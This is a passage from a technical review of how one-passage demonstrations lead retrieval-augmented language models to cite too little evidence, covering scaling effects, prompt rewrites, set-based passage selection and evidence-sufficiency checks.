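The values below are invented to show how this could produce the most harm in the middle.

| Model | Ability | Detection | Resistance | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
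| Very small | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Very large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9% |

A very small model has little ability to retrieve several passages, and it may not learn the one-passage pattern from the demonstrations. A medium-sized model learns the pattern and follows it, while a very large one learns it but still retrieves the passages the question needs. Comparing only the small and medium models would therefore suggest that larger models are more prone to the shortcut, while comparing only the medium and very large ones would suggest the opposite.

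PaLM's results on hindsight neglect fit this explanation well, since its accuracy was lowest at 8 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues similarly speculate that mid-sized models perform an easier "distractor" task and that large ones learn to ignore it. The difference between the two OLMo3 models also fits, if both are in the size range where harm declines as models grow. The small vision-language models that made little use of their demonstrations fit too.

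DoubleDipper's True/False results fit the expected pattern but support it only weakly. Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B started with almost the same evidence score, so a difference in ability can't easily explain why only Mistral did worse. The results on natural questions don't show the pattern.

Uniform "cat" labels reduced the accuracy of models with about a billion parameters to 0%, which is a problem for the simplest version of the conjecture. A repeated word is presumably easy enough for even these models to detect. The formula also omits the roughly 50% accuracy that a model can lose even if it only guesses between two labels. Qwen3-8B had the largest accuracy gap between balanced and uniform labels of the models in that experiment, as expected if more able models have more accuracy to lose.

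Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, still asked needless questions after its uniform dialogues, so "very large" can't mean a fixed number of parameters. The size at which resistance catches up would have to depend on the task and the training. The conjecture could then fit almost any single result. A fair test would measure all three abilities separately in several sizes of one model family, then check whether they predict how much uniform demonstrations harm models of each size.

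### How far the evidence reaches current models

Most of the evidence that larger models are more likely to follow accidental patterns comes from models released before 2024, including GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, Gopher and the original PaLM. The 2026 studies by Wen, Yang, Wang and their colleagues use newer models, but only ones with downloadable weights, which are not the strongest available.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They varied how long the models reasoned rather than model size. Longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. In a new task, the models predicted grades from several features, some of them misleading. Without demonstrations, longer reasoning led some models to rely on the wrong features. Adding demonstrations largely corrected this.

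Even these models are more than a year old, and DoubleDipper's are older, so a developer can't assume that being large makes a current model immune.

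## Which changes to the examples or the system help?

The most direct remedy is to use demonstrations that need different numbers of passages, but nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces the shortcut. Changes to the system around the model have better evidence. Choosing passages as a set and checking whether the evidence is complete have both improved answers to multi-hop questions, though they usually require extra computation. Better-written demonstrations also improve answers, even if each still cites a single passage.

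### Rewriting the prompt

The Graft-De Rijp prompt could use these three demonstrations instead of its own:

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which lies further east, Marquette or De Pue? | Passage 17 | Marquette |
| Which botanical garden is larger, the Parc botanique de Neuvic or the one at the University of Strasbourg? | Passages 0 and 15 | The Parc botanique de Neuvic |
| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Three added passages | Pound sterling |

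The first question needs only passage 17, which places Marquette east of De Pue. The second needs two passages, because the areas of the gardens (6 and 3.5 hectares) are in different ones. The third is the three-step chain from MuSiQue, so whoever writes the prompt has to add its passages to the list.

No fixed number of passages fits all three demonstrations. If each cited two, a model could learn to always cite two instead of one, and might then add an irrelevant passage when one is enough. Varying the number without regard to the questions would not help either, because the model needs to learn how the number depends on the question. For example, a demonstration that cited two passages for the Marquette question would suggest that the number is arbitrary.

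Even demonstrations that cite different numbers of passages can share an accidental pattern. If they asked about one garden, two gardens and three towns, the rule "cite one passage for each name in the question" would fit them all, but it would produce only one citation for the Graft-De Rijp question, which names one place. The demonstrations in the table avoid this pattern because the Marquette question has two names and needs one passage, while the Billy Giles question has one name and needs three.

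The new prompt takes more work to prepare. DoubleDipper's question writer is given one passage at a time, so it could not have written the second or third demonstration. The three added passages would add roughly 400 tokens at the average length in MuSiQue. The prompt might also only partly work, since real models sometimes keep following a rule after a counterexample has ruled it out. If the real questions are True/False, some of the demonstrations should be too.

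### Choosing varied or complex demonstrations

In 2022, Levy and colleagues looked for varied demonstrations that together cover the features of the test question. That same year, Fu and colleagues, cited in *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), chose demonstrations for their complexity. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes evidence that a set's usefulness depends on its overall composition as well as on the quality of each example.

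Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared several ways of choosing demonstrations from a large pool. One method picks the examples most similar to the test question. Another picks them one at a time, each time taking the example with the highest score:

score = α × similarity to the question + (1 − α) × diversity

An example's diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to the examples already chosen. In the main experiments, α was 1/2. The table shows percent accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations.

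| Method | Film review sentiment | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Database queries (GeoQuery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.3 | 76.0 | 12.5 |
| Most similar | 94.1 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
| Similar and diverse | 92.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks. Their GeoQuery results support this. Selecting examples for both similarity and diversity beat selecting for similarity alone by 8 to 11 points in all three model families. On SQuAD, the combined method did no better than similarity alone, but random selection, which also produces varied examples, did better than both.

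None of their tasks was multi-hop retrieval. Their measure of diversity compares the texts of the examples, so it would probably not detect the one-passage pattern in DoubleDipper's demonstrations, which already differ in subject. To prevent the shortcut, a selection method would have to count the passages each demonstration needs. Choosing only complex demonstrations could instead teach a model to always cite several passages.

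### A better writer for the demonstrations

Cattan and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would write better demonstrations. They replaced Gemma 2 2B with Gemini Pro and kept everything else the same, including the single passage per demonstration. Average answer scores rose for all eight models, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Gemma 9B gained the most, rising from 61.2 to 63.5.

Scores improved mostly on questions that need several passages. They rose on HotpotQA for every model, by 2.5 points on average, and on PIR by 5.5. On Lost, where one passage is enough, the average score hardly changed. So one-passage demonstrations can become more useful for multi-evidence questions even if they are no more varied.

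The researchers suggest that future models could improve the results further. But the researchers report only answer scores for this test, so the models may have cited as few passages as before. A developer could combine two remedies, better writing and more variety, by asking a strong model to write questions that need different numbers of passages. This would take an additional call to a larger model for each new set of passages.

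### Fewer demonstrations, or clearer instructions

Adding demonstrations can eventually make a model perform worse. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They asked seven models to classify software requirements, with 0 to 160 examples in the prompt. On the larger of their two datasets, four models, including GPT-4o, did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start.

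This decline is probably a different problem from the one-passage shortcut. Tang and colleagues took examples from each class in turn, so the examples didn't all have the same label, and they attribute the decline mainly to models' difficulty with long prompts. Cutting DoubleDipper's three demonstrations to one would still leave the one-passage pattern in place.

Removing all the demonstrations would remove the pattern, but also their benefits. Without demonstrations, Llama's average evidence F1 on the True/False sets was 14 points higher, but its average answer score over all seven test sets fell from 59.9 to 53.1. A developer who mainly needs complete citations might accept the lower answer score.

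An instruction such as "cite every passage the answer depends on, and no others" adds only a few tokens. It may not be enough, because Gopher generated needless questions even though its instruction allowed for expressions with no unknowns. The instruction should not set a minimum, since models pad their lists to reach it. Chat formatting is another easy change to try, as it reduced the harm from uniform labels in two models.

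### Choosing passages as a set

Many systems use a reranker, which scores each passage separately and keeps a fixed number, often five. If the top passages all cover the same step of a chain, the answer will lack the others. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a model called SetR that chooses the passages together. It receives twenty candidates from a search system and works in three steps:

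1. It lists the information needed to answer the question.
2. It finds the passages that contain each piece of information.
3. It selects a set of passages that covers as much of the information as possible.

For the Graft-De Rijp question, the first step should list both the province and the person in charge of it, which would make SetR more likely to select passage 18 as well as passage 6.

The prompt explicitly allows any number of passages, but its example of the output format has two. SetR selected an average of 2.91 passages with the better of two search systems, so it did not always copy the number in the example.

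Lee and colleagues trained SetR from Llama 3.1 8B on 40,000 questions for which GPT-4o had chosen the passages. Another copy of Llama 3.1 8B then wrote answers from the passages SetR selected. Answer F1 was 38.1 on HotpotQA and 15.4 on MuSiQue, compared with 34.5 and 13.3 when GPT-4o reranked the candidates and kept five. A reranker that the researchers trained from the same base model with labels from GPT-4o also scored lower than SetR, at 35.0 and 12.8, which suggests that choosing passages as a set helps in itself.

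SetR was better at leaving out irrelevant passages than at finding missing ones. On MultiHopRAG, a benchmark built from news articles, 22.7% of the passages SetR selected were correct, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o's reranking, but its recall was only slightly higher, at 36.7% compared with 36.0%. SetR can't select a passage that the search system failed to return.

Listing the required information did little to improve the answers. A version of SetR trained to write only its final selection had an answer F1 of 37.8 on HotpotQA, almost the same as the full version. It wrote an average of 11 tokens per question, while the full version wrote 317. With both versions, the model that writes the answer has fewer passages to read. On HotpotQA, that model's average input was 1,426 tokens with a reranker and 432 with the full version of SetR.

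### Scoring combinations of passages

Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Independent Passages*, take a similar approach without having a language model write out its selection. Their method, AdaPCR, first retrieves five passages for the question. It then attaches each of these to the question in turn and uses the longer text as a new query, which returns five possible second passages. This produces 5 single passages and 25 pairs, and AdaPCR keeps whichever has the highest score. The score of a pair is:

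score(first, second) = cosine similarity of (question + first passage) and second passage

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Passage 18 has little in common with the Graft-De Rijp question, but once passage 6 is added to the query, the query and passage 18 both mention North Holland.

Before training, AdaPCR answered 17.1% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 12.8% for a standard method that takes the top two passages. After Ko and colleagues trained both methods to favour passages that made the correct answer more likely, the difference shrank to 0.4 to 0.6 points. That is four to six questions out of about 1,000, which could easily be chance.

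Both methods could supply two passages, so the comparison doesn't show whether AdaPCR prevents a system from stopping at one passage. AdaPCR also never selects more than two passages, which is too few for many MuSiQue questions. Its main overhead is five additional searches per question.

A newer method can score sets of different sizes. In *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, Song and Lee (2026) created training examples by adding, removing or replacing passages in the correct set. They ranked these sets by recall and used precision only to break ties. A complete set with one irrelevant passage therefore ranks above an incomplete set with no irrelevant passages. Evidence F1 can instead favour the incomplete set if the complete one contains enough irrelevant passages.

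Thirty candidate passages can form more than a billion sets, so the system starts with single passages and repeatedly extends only the most promising sets. Across three multi-hop benchmarks, its advantage over scoring passages separately tended to grow with the number of steps between the question and the evidence. Combining set scores with separate passage scores improved answers further. The system selected evidence up to 15 times faster than systems that use a large language model to select it, and its answers were competitive.

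### Checking the evidence before answering

With a sufficiency check, the model that writes the answer no longer decides when to stop searching. One-passage demonstrations in its prompt then can't make the search end early, although the model might still cite only one of the passages it receives. The check can be a simple prompt, as in *MARA* (2026), where a model labels the evidence "Sufficient", "Partially Sufficient" or "Insufficient".

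Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model to make this decision and identify what is missing. One example asks which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in. The first search may find that the director is Chris Columbus but not where he was born. The checking model should report the missing birthplace, which the system adds to the next query. A language model then copies the useful sentences from the new documents, and the check runs again, with a limit of four searches.

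With a keyword search method, S2G-RAG scored an answer F1 of 56.5 on HotpotQA and 48.6 on 2Wiki. An earlier system, which instead checked a provisional answer, scored 43.3 and 40.2. On TriviaQA, where one article is often enough, the gain was only 2.3 points. The systems also differ in how they search and shorten documents, so the check may not account for the whole improvement. Each extra round adds a search and at least two model calls.

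Simply telling a model to refuse when evidence is missing works poorly. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave this instruction to 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence.

The researchers built a separate checker, RINSE, that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model's internal activations indicate that the passages are sufficient together. RINSE ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one about 84% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 78% when asked directly. RINSE typically takes 36.5 milliseconds per question.

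The benefit was smaller when RINSE was used to decide whether the 12 models should answer at all. They answered fewer of the insufficient cases (51.1%, down from 63.6%) but also fewer of the sufficient ones (78.3%, down from 86.1%), so a developer would get fewer unsupported answers but more unnecessary refusals.

A checker that judges whether the evidence is sufficient can also learn a shortcut. If researchers create the insufficient examples by deleting a passage, the checker can spot them by counting passages. On one dataset that Chen and colleagues used, the count alone identified the sufficient set 89% of the time. Replacing the needed passage with a related but unhelpful one keeps the count the same, though it may leave other clues.

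*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the system extracts facts from the passages and tests whether the answer follows logically from them. If it does, the system returns only the passages that the derivation needs. If not, it declines to answer and lists what is missing. For the Graft-De Rijp question, it should return passages 6 and 18 without the passage about Strasbourg. The guarantee holds only if the search has found the evidence and the system has correctly identified what the question requires and how the facts connect.

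### Citing passages that are not needed

Any remedy that makes a model cite more passages may make it cite too many. Unneeded citations give readers more to check, and irrelevant passages can mislead a model that uses them to answer. Lee and colleagues found that adding passages to the input often made answers worse.

However, missing a step may do more harm. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports accuracy on scientific multi-hop questions by how many of the necessary steps appeared in the retrieved text or partial answers. Among runs where the retrieved text supported few of the model's sentences, accuracy was 30.6% when coverage of the steps was low and 66.7% when it was high. Some of this difference may arise because the steps of easier questions are also easier to cover.

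A test should count the two errors separately. With *C* for the cited passages and *G* for the annotated ones:

missing passages = number in *G* but not in *C*

unneeded passages = number in *C* but not in *G*

The average evidence count can hide both missing and irrelevant citations. Suppose a model answers two questions that each need two passages. It cites only one correct passage for the first question, and both correct passages plus an irrelevant one for the second. Its average count is two, which matches the number needed, although neither set of citations is right.

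A model that had learned to cite two passages every time would include one unneeded citation on every question in Lost, even if it always found the right passage. On other datasets, a person should check a sample of the citations counted as unneeded, because some may be valid alternatives that the annotators left out.
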